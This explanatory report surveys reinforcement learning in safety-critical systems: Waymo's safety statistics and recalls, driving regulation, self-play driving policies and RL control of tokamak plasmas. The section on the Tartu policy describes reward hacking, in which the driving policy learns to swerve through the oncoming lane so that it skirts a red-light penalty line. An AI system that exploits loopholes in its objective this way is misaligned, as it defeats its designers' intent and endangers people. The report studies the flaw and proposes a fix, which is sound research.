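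Empty cars are a more awkward problem, because a car on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of comparable human ones. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This adjustment cannot be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction, because Jang measured only how bad crashes were once they had happened. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the improvement.

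The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, old cars and late-night driving. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly accounts for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. These comparisons do not show that Waymo drives more safely than a sober, attentive person by the same margin, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

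### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it has too few miles. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Under the rule of three, a developer needs about 224 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than the 2022 rate, or roughly 270 million for a rate of 1.1. A single death raises the first figure to about 354 million. Kalra and Paddock made this argument in 2016 and concluded that developers could not prove such cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

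Waymo's total is now about the size the formula requires, but this is not conclusive. The formula requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The company advises against using a national average.

The test is also hard to pass. A car with one fifth of the human death rate would be expected to have 0.6 deaths in 224 million miles. It would therefore have a 45% chance of at least one death, and so of failing to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

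### Why an update weakens older evidence

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would give less certain results, and because recent miles make up most of the total. It relies on its release procedure to judge each new version. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, but it can hide a decline in safety. If earlier versions drove 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new one drove 10 million miles at twice that rate, the pooled rate would rise to 0.70, well within the range that chance would explain.

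It is also impractical to wait until each version has driven enough miles to demonstrate its safety. Waymo had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, one version would need more than a year to drive 224 million miles without a death.

A software update can introduce a new fault, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In 2025 Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Miles driven before the August release therefore provided no evidence about this fault. It arose from a feature that keeps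 the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, because the software could treat the waiting car as an obstruction and drive on.

The evidence for the repair had the same problem. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that it updated every affected car by 17 November. Two weeks later, the Austin school district had recorded a 20th violation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked at all, since most of the incidents it knew of happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

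### Training traffic to cause crashes sooner

Simulation can supply more miles, but crashes are as rare in a faithful simulator as they are on real roads. Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by using DRL to train the surrounding traffic, not the car under test, to create dangerous situations. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and useless for this training, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

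Aggressive traffic causes too many crashes, so the testers must correct the count. Let x be everything the other vehicles do in one encounter, p(x) its probability in natural traffic, q(x) its probability in the trained traffic, and C(x) the chance that the tested car crashes. The natural crash rate is

E_p[ C(x) ] = E_q[ C(x) · p(x)/q(x) ]

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. In an example with invented numbers, a driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 natural encounters, and one in 100 of these cut-ins ends in a crash. The true rate is therefore one crash per million encounters. The trained traffic cuts in dangerously in half of its encounters, so 10,000 encounters produce 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weighted total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 encounters, which matches the true rate of one per million. Natural traffic would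 have needed 50 million encounters to produce 50 crashes.

Feng and colleagues reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. They also tested a real automated car on two tracks, adding simulated vehicles to what it perceived.

The estimate is unbiased only if the trained traffic sometimes tries every manoeuvre that could cause a crash in natural traffic, and if p(x) describes real drivers correctly. A manoeuvre that is never tried adds nothing to the total. If real drivers cut in twice as often as p(x) assumes, the resulting crashes get half the weight they should. The method avoids the long wait for rare events, but it does not correct for differences between the simulator and real roads.

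*TeraSim* (2025) also estimates crash rates from simulated natural traffic. In about 6,000 episodes, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or once every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times the paper's figure for human drivers, 1.86 crashes per million miles. A planner that crashes this often can be measured without special methods, but one as good as a human driver would need them. The planner was given perfect information about its surroundings, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

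### Faults that caused few crashes

Adversarial traffic finds failures that other vehicles can provoke, but Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concerned other kinds of failure. In April the company decided to recall 3,791 robotaxis (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026) because they could drive into flooded roads at higher speeds. According to the recall report to NHTSA, the interim remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places likely to flood. This made the operating domain smaller while Waymo worked on the software.

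Waymo's cars had more trouble with freeway construction zones. The company stopped freeway service in May after its cars drove into closed areas, and recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June. In its report to NHTSA, it blamed software that failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

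California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

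Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the November freeway incidents, but there were very few of them. Even ten incursions without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a collision in each was below 26%. Waymo's crash comparison doesn't help because it leaves out freeways.

In two of these faults, those involving school buses and construction zones, the car gave one aim priority over another. Either a badly weighted reward or a hand-written rule could cause this, and Waymo's description of the school-bus fault as the result of a designed feature fits a rule at least as well as a reward. The recalls are therefore evidence about the complete system, not about reinforcement learning in particular. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa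 Monica.

### What the regulator sees of Tesla

NHTSA has less information about Tesla. It has two investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a person behind the wheel must supervise. It opened one in 2024 after crashes in conditions such as fog and sun glare, and the other in 2025 after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Customers were already using the software on public roads when both investigations opened. Crash reports and complaints do not show how often the software handled fog or red lights correctly, and if a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, there may be no report.

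The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, has no driver to intervene. Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, which is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules. Its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA is asking for the process and technical data behind the certification, and one issue is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car.

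The notice does not mention how Tesla trained the driving software. Tesla has published no technical account of what reinforcement learning contributes to the software that is comparable to the papers by Waymo's researchers. There is therefore too little documentation to attribute good or bad results in Tesla's cars to reinforcement learning.

### Certifying a car and approving one

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. The federal standards mostly concern equipment. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) lists rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors among those NHTSA is now rewriting. A driverless car that keeps the usual controls needs no special federal approval, however its software was trained. A manufacturer that removes them can ask for an exemption for up to 2,500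 vehicles a year. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received an exemption in July 2026, while Tesla did not ask for one, as Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* explains. Even a perfect result in the Cybercab audit would be very little evidence of how the car behaves at a construction site.

California also requires a permit. When the DMV approved commercial service by Waymo and its then competitor Cruise in 2021, it required each company to define its operating domain, certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe, and hold $5 million in insurance or a bond, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service*. Each company still judged its own evidence, but the state can restrict a permit, which is how it could take Waymo off the freeways within a week.

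European countries and Japan apply the United Nations system of vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. Under this system, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it, and other participating countries recognise the approval. UN Regulation No. 157 applies the system to automated lane keeping on motorways. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle before it is used. The Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver used in Waymo's benchmark. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its date for bringing the Act fully into effect.

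Prior approval would let an authority ask for the evidence before passengers and bystanders bear the risk, but it would not make that evidence easier to produce. An authority that approved Waymo's software in July 2025 would have examined a version without the school-bus fault. To protect children in Austin, it would also have had to review the August update and think to test it beside a stationary bus.

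## Drivers trained only by self-play, and the test policies built for Tartu

Waymo's researchers started from recordings of human driving and added a reward later. Self-play can work without recordings. Copies of one policy control all or many of the road users in a simulator, and they all learn by trial and error at the same time. This method has produced Go and chess programs stronger than any person, but the rules of those games completely define winning. A driver also has to anticipate what other people will do at a junction, and a policy trained only with copies of itself has had no chance to learn that.

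### How Gigaflow trains a driver

Much of the recent work builds on Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Each simulated world starts with up to 150 road users at random places on one of eight maps, which the program also stretches, skews and mirrors. Every road user gets a type (car, lorry, cyclist or pedestrian) and a list of waypoints to reach. A single network with six million parameters chooses every road user's next action, so none of the traffic is scripted. Its inputs include the nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the positions and speeds of neighbouring road users, but not where those neighbours are going.

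The reward for road user i combines several terms, each with its own weight:

Rᵢ = cᵢ₁r₁ + cᵢ₂r₂ + …

The terms reward reaching waypoints and staying centred in the lane, and penalise collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The program draws the weights on these terms at random for each road user and gives them to the network as input. A driver with a small weight on red lights learns to run them when that saves time, and a few drivers will even drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's weights, so each has to cope with neighbours whose habits it does not know. After training, an engineer can get a cautious or an aggressive driver from the same network by changing the weights it is given.

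The network learns by proximal policy optimisation. Like Feng and colleagues, the researchers remove uneventful moments from the training data. They discard up to 80% of the samples, those in which the action turned out about as well as the critic had predicted.

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days, nearly four times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026. At the quoted rate of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000. The scale matters because some skills appear only late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 5 billion training samples, cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to merge. All the cars got through reliably only after 100 billion samples.

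### What the benchmark results measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three public benchmarks without training it on the benchmarks' driving data. CARLA uses invented towns and hand-designed incidents, while nuPlan and Waymax use scenes recorded on real roads. On each benchmark, the policy beat the best earlier result, which came from a system built for that benchmark. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, up from about 92. Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's, so the CARLA roads were not entirely new to the policy.

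In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The developers examined all of them and attributed five to the policy. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. These are the developers' own judgements, but they published videos of every reported infraction, so others can check them.

The researchers report that the policy drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, and they compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers. But in this test copies of the policy controlled all the traffic, with their weights set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances to the cars' motion. The result shows how rarely cautious copies crash when they meet only one another, so it can't be read as a crash rate among people.

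### A policy for the streets of Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to put a self-play policy into a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report on their first candidate policies, which they trained on a detailed map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles in a 200 m square, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. The better of their two networks, a Transformer, had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's network and trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow.

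On CARLA's standard test routes, the Transformer had a driving score of 29 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. It collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it often left the route and broke traffic rules. The team then built situations on the Tartu map to find out which rules the policy had learned.

| Situation | Scenarios | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| A turn that first needs a lane change | 128 | Turned from the wrong lane once |
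| Two cars on course to collide, one behind a stop line | 63 | No collisions; the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| A pedestrian waiting at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| A pedestrian walking over the crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and in front in 15% |

The policy almost always turned from the correct lane without being directly rewarded for it, which is a success for self-play. One failure in 128 still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3.7% on the failure rate. The policy also changed lanes late, only one to three seconds before left turns.

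The absence of collisions at the junction is less reassuring than it seems, because the driver behind the stop line should give way, but in most cases the other driver did. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one of the 63 scenarios, and they found no evidence that it used the lines. Copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other without the rule that human drivers use.

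### How the reward permits driving round a red light

The traffic-light failure is a clear case of reward hacking. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. A car that touches the line while it is red receives −C_red, where C_red is a weight between 0 and 1. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. For their tests, the researchers set C_red to 1, which gives the car these choices:

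| Action at a red light | Red-light term | Reward for the next waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the line | 0 | 0.25, after the wait |
| Drive over the line | −1 | 0.25, at once |
| Drive round the line through the oncoming lane | 0 | 0.25, slightly later |

The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car that swings out and back never touches it. Another term penalises driving the wrong way, by at most about 0.025 per step. The simulator runs ten steps per second, so one second against the traffic reduces the reward by at most about 0.25, equal to the reward for one waypoint and to a quarter of the penalty for crossing the line. Waiting avoids both penalties but delays all the later waypoints, which lowers their discounted value. If the light stays red long enough and no car is coming, a short detour can be the best choice under the reward as written.

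The law forbids entering the junction on red, but the reward only penalises touching a line. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising driving through the junction on red, which would close this loophole.

They inspected 110 red-light violations on CARLA and classed about 16% (roughly 18) as reward hacking. Most of the rest arose because CARLA, unlike the Tartu reward, counts a violation if a car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations, although its lights and penalty appear to have been very similar. The loophole therefore made the behaviour possible, but something else, perhaps the amount of training or the choice of maps, influenced whether a policy learned it.

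The policy ignored stop signs because the researchers treated every stop or yield line as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing it. They did this because the Tartu map does not distinguish the two signs, and yield signs are far more common there. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the policy did not need to give way to another car. In 24% it stopped for another car, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

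### Why copies are poor stand-ins for people

Suppose two cars reach a junction together, and each driver gets 1 for going first, 0.8 for going second, 0 if both keep waiting and −10 for a crash. "The main road goes first" is a stable convention, because a driver who alone departs from it scores less. "The side road goes first" is equally stable and earns the same total. Self-play can settle on either one, or on a mixture that depends on speed and distance, because nothing in the reward favours the convention in the traffic code.

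This does no harm among copies, since they all learned the same convention. But a human driver on the main road expects cars on the side road to wait. If the policy pulls out because its copies would have let it in, the human has to brake, and may brake later than a copy would. A copy can respond at the simulator's next step, a tenth of a second away, while a person usually needs several times as long.

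Training with random reward weights prepares the policy for some unusual neighbours, but the resulting collisions show how much it depends on cooperation. In the last part of the Transformer's training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle whose collision weight was below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so a driver with a strong incentive to avoid collisions could do little about a reckless one. Careless neighbours also differ from human drivers, and neither represents an opponent trained to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

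### Anchoring self-play to human driving

One remedy is to bring human data back as a guide. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) first take a reference model π_ref, trained by imitation on recorded traffic, which gives the probability that a human driver would choose each action. They then train a much smaller policy π by self-play with the reward

r = r_task + α log π_ref(a|s)

and subtract a second quantity from the training objective:

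β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β Σₐ π(a) log[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

The task reward covers waypoints, collisions and leaving the road. The logarithm penalises actions that people rarely take. With α = 1, the penalty is 0.7 for an action to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. The second quantity compares the policy's distribution of possible actions with a person's, and is zero when the two match. At the junction, recorded drivers with priority rarely stop for the side road, so the reference model should penalise stopping there heavily and push the copies towards the human convention.

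Chang and colleagues tested this on the Waymo traffic benchmark that Peng and colleagues used. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, the anchored version 0.741, and the imitation model that served as the reference 0.766. In their best attempts, ordinary self-play strayed from the recorded paths by 12.7 m on average and the anchored version by 4.1 m. The anchored policy was less realistic than its reference but ran about ten times as fast, which is useful for its purpose of providing traffic to test other driving software. The benchmark measures resemblance to recordings over eight seconds, not how real people would respond to the policy. The reference model is also probably least reliable in dangerous situations, where recordings are scarce.

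In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 100 maps and tested them among cars that followed a simple formula for keeping their distance. Adding half an hour of human demonstrations cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps with no human data brought the rate down to 5.8%, so more varied roads reduced collisions much more than these amounts of human data did.

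### From object lists to camera images

All these policies receive a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A car has to extract that list from its sensors, or drive from the images directly. Training a large image network by self-play would be extremely slow, so in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) divide the work into three stages. They first train a small teacher by self-play on object lists, as in Gigaflow. A camera-based student then controls every car in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes, and learns to copy what the teacher would do in each situation the student gets into. The student therefore learns to recover from its own mistakes, which behavioural cloning seldom teaches. Finally, the researchers adapt the image-processing part of the network to real photographs and leave the planning part unchanged.

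They tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets as realistic images. It scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human trajectories and 38.1 for that network with extra simulated data. But on average it completed only half of each route, and in the most difficult group of scenes it scored 21.6, while the network trained on human trajectories scored 32.5. Self-play can therefore compete with imitation on this test, though both perform poorly.

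### Self-play against training a single car

These comparisons don't show whether the copies are needed. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train one car while the others replay recordings or follow a formula. The car and electronics maker Xiaomi tried training with and without copies in *DriveZero* (2026). Its driving policy, DriveRL, learned in scenes taken from nuPlan recordings. In one version the policy controlled a single car, and in the other it also controlled up to ten surrounding vehicles.

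Over six nuPlan tests, the single-car version averaged 93.01 and the best of four self-play versions averaged 93.11. That self-play version scored higher on three tests and lower on three, and the other self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. Self-play used a quarter as many simulated worlds but twice as many training updates, so the comparison was not quite even. Xiaomi also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate the scores. Under these conditions, a difference of 0.1 points is too small to count as an advantage.

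Xiaomi blames the nuPlan benchmark, where the other cars replay recordings or follow a formula, so a policy gains little from handling natural interactions well. This is plausible, and it would also make Gigaflow's high scores on such benchmarks limited evidence of how it would handle human traffic. But it does not show that self-play helps a policy deal with people, because none of the six tests included people who could react.

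The benchmark's score also ignores red lights, as does the reward of the DriveRL version behind Xiaomi's main results. When the researchers added a red-light penalty in a separate experiment, violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the human driver had complied. All six benchmark scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so a developer choosing between the two policies by score would pick the one that runs more red lights.

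### Which of these policies have driven a real car

The Gigaflow, Tartu and SPACeR results come entirely from simulation. The camera-based student learned from some real images, but its driving results come from simulators and recorded scenes. Sisask and colleagues consider their policies' collision rates too high for real roads. Their simulator also gives the policies a perfect view of their surroundings. They plan to add hidden objects and detection errors before testing a policy in Tartu.

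According to *DriveZero*, Xiaomi ran DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. For this version, Xiaomi turned on self-play, set up the training scenes from its own recordings, and added errors from the cars' perception software to the training data. Separate software in the car detected objects and mapped the road, so the car was not driven by the camera-only network that did well on the benchmarks. Xiaomi published a video but no mileage, collision count or rate of human intervention. Its account is evidence that a policy trained partly by self-play can control a car among people, but it can't be used to estimate how often that policy fails.

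## Magnetic control of plasma, from the TCV tokamak to DIII-D, EAST and EXL-50U

Fusion researchers have published more about their tests on real machines than Xiaomi has about its road tests. Since 2022, several teams have used policies trained by DRL to control the magnets of experimental tokamaks, and have measured how closely the plasma followed its targets. The runs lasted from about a tenth of a second to a few seconds, and a conventional controller controlled the plasma beforehand.

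### Why the plasma needs fast control

A tokamak confines a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. One set of coils produces a strong magnetic field that runs the long way round the ring. A current in the plasma makes the field lines spiral. A second set, the poloidal field coils, drives this current, holds the plasma in place and shapes it. Many shapes include an X-point, a place on the plasma's boundary from which field lines lead escaping heat and particles to plates built to receive them.

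Tall plasmas retain heat better than round ones. To stretch a plasma, coils above and below it carry current in the same direction as the plasma does, and parallel currents attract. Halfway between the coils, the two pulls cancel. If the plasma drifts upwards, the upper coil pulls harder and the lower one less, so a small displacement z₀ grows:

z(t) = z₀e^(γt)

Currents induced in the metal vessel slow this growth but do not stop it. At a growth rate γ of 1,400 per second, the displacement doubles every 0.5 ms, so a controller that acts every 0.1 ms can respond about five times in that interval. If the controller fails, the plasma hits the wall and disrupts, meaning it suddenly loses its confinement and puts heat and mechanical loads on the machine.

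On EXL-50U, which the Chinese company ENN operates, 95 of 251 discharges (single runs of the machine) ended in a disruption, and vertical displacement caused 77% of these disruptions (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*).

### How conventional controllers work

Before a discharge, engineers calculate the coil currents that should produce the planned plasma. During the discharge, separate feedback loops correct the plasma current, the radial position and the vertical position. Each loop is usually a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which turns the error e into a command u:

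u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second removes persistent offsets, and the third damps rapid changes. Engineers choose the three gains K.

Shape is harder to control because no sensor measures it directly. Magnetic sensors around the vessel pick up the combined field of the coils and the plasma. A reconstruction program then searches for the plasma current distribution that best fits the readings and satisfies the Grad–Shafranov equation, which describes a ring of plasma whose pressure balances the magnetic force. On the American tokamak DIII-D, this reconstruction feeds a shape loop that commands 18 coils 4,000 times a second (Subbotin, Sorokin et al., 2025). A separate vertical loop runs at 20,000 times a second and estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of sensor readings.

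Every coil affects the whole shape, so the controller has to work out which combination of currents moves one feature and leaves the others alone. Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, describe the method on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade. For small changes in the coil currents I, the shape parameters P change by

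δP = S δI, so the controller requests δI = V δP

where V is the pseudoinverse of the sensitivity matrix S. Each column of V is a "virtual circuit". Suppose that 1 kA in coil A moves the plasma's outer edge by 2 cm and its inner edge by 1 cm, and that coil B does the reverse. To move only the outer edge by 1 cm, the controller adds 0.67 kA to A and takes 0.33 kA from B.

S changes with the plasma and takes at least several seconds to calculate, so operators calculate a few virtual circuits in advance and switch between them at preset times. These circuits work well when the plasma is close to the planned one but become less accurate as it departs from the plan. Each new shape also requires expert work.

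### One network for all the coils

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced this arrangement with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland with a vessel 1.5 m high. The network takes 92 magnetic and current measurements and the experiment's targets as input, without a reconstruction of the plasma's shape, and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

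The researchers trained the policy in a simulator that calculates the currents in the coils and vessel and solves the Grad–Shafranov equation for the plasma. The simulator does not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, so for each episode they drew the plasma's resistance, its relative pressure and the concentration of its current at random. They hid these values from the policy, which had to cope with the whole range. They also added the noise, delays and voltage offsets they had found on the real machine.

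Other tasks take half of each 0.1 ms cycle, so the network has 50 microseconds to calculate its output. This limits it to about 266,000 parameters and no memory. The critic is needed only in training, so it could be larger and have a memory. Memory helps because the readings are incomplete, and critics without it did worse even with several times as many parameters. Training used 5,000 simulators in parallel and usually took one to three days. The discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps, or 10 ms of plasma time.

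The reward scores each objective between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the formula from their follow-up work, which amounts to

q(x) = min{ 1, 2 / (1 + 19^((x − g)/(b − g))) }

Here x is the error, g is an error good enough for full marks, and b is a bad error that scores 0.1. With the 2022 settings for shape, g = 0.5 cm and b = 5 cm, an error of 1 cm scores 0.84. A weighted average then combines the scores:

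reward = Σ wᵢqᵢe^(αqᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αqᵢ)

A negative α gives the lowest scores the most influence. With α = −5 and equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33 instead of their average of 0.6, so the policy gains most by improving its lowest score.

The simulation ends immediately, with a large negative reward, if it breaches an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, or reaches conditions in which the researchers know the simulator to be inaccurate. The policy thus learns to avoid states where its training would be unreliable. The researchers also used the reward to work around a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil current changes direction, so they penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero.

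On the machine, the usual controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. The researchers did not adjust the network after training. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the main experiments.

| Plasma | Error in plasma current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence: stretch, move, add an X-point, ramp down | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall plasma, 1.9 times as high as wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
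| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

For the basic sequence, the team's targets were 5 kA and 2 cm. The tall plasma had the growth rate of 1,400 per second used in the example above. In another experiment, the policy held two separate plasmas, one above the other, for the full 200 ms of the test. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably do this too, but expect they would take much more design work.

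These results show that policies trained only in simulation can control real plasmas in many shapes. They provide little evidence about reliability, because the paper presents about one discharge for each plasma, each with its own policy, and one repeat without heating. It reports no side-by-side test against TCV's conventional controller. The paper measures shape errors using a reconstruction that typically agrees with camera images to about 1 cm, so differences of a few millimetres may not be real. Some quantities also settled at slightly wrong values, an error that the integral term of a PID controller is designed to correct.

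### Better scores, and a disruption

Tracey and colleagues tried to reduce these errors and the training time. The 2022 reward gave the maximum score to any shape error below 0.5 cm, so reducing the error further did not increase the reward. A narrower reward, with g = 0 and b = 2.5 cm, gives an error of 0.4 cm a score of only 0.77. In a simulated task of holding a fixed shape, it cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

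In the snowflake task, policies trained from the start with a narrow reward for X-point position often failed to create the second X-point, because nearly every early attempt scored close to zero. Training first with a loose reward and then with the narrow one reduced the X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 cm.

To remove lasting errors in the plasma current, the team gave the policy the average error so far as an extra input, much like an integral term. They also started some simulators partway through the discharge, so the policy could train on the difficult later stages without first completing the earlier ones. This cut training for one task from 40 hours to about 10.

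On TCV, the narrower reward did not help with holding a fixed shape:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training, narrower reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The policy with the narrower reward had half the simulated error of the updated baseline but a larger error on TCV. Each TCV figure comes from one discharge, so the difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, the plasma's resistance that day may have been near the edge of the training range, and the more finely tuned policy may have tolerated this less well.

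In the snowflake experiment, the policy reduced the distance between the two X-points from 34 cm to 6.7 cm. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the hand-over. The average X-point error was lower than in the 2022 experiment (1.74 cm compared with 3.66 cm), but it covers only the period before control was lost, so it does not reflect the disruption.

### What later experiments added

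Subbotin and colleagues, most of them at the company Next Step Fusion, applied the method to DIII-D. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a policy on HL-3, a Chinese machine. Xing's team tested one on EXL-50U.

| Device | Discharges | Tracking error | Comparison with the existing controller | What stayed conventional |
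|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D | 11 scored | Mostly under 1.2 cm in shape | None | Control before the takeover; fast vertical loop optional |
| HL-3 | One described in detail, with 400 ms of control | 0.34 cm in plasma radius, in simulation | Policy trained to reproduce a discharge run by PID | Shape reconstruction, done by a neural network |
| EXL-50U | More than 10, of which 7 scored | Typically 1–5 mm in height | PID in the preceding 100 ms | All loops except vertical position |

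The DIII-D policies read raw magnetic signals and replace both the shape reconstruction and the shape control loop. The team tested them late in discharges to avoid disturbing other research. At first, the conventional vertical control loop stayed on as support. In one discharge, the team switched it off after the policy had taken over and saw no drop in control quality before the discharge ended.

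These experiments also exposed a flaw in the training. The first policies were trained on simulated plasmas that cooled during each episode. In strongly heated plasmas, their errors grew with the pressure, and in one discharge the plasma's outer edge moved noticeably towards the wall. The team then trained new policies with temperature and density profiles that stayed constant within each episode but varied between episodes, and their errors no longer grew with the pressure.

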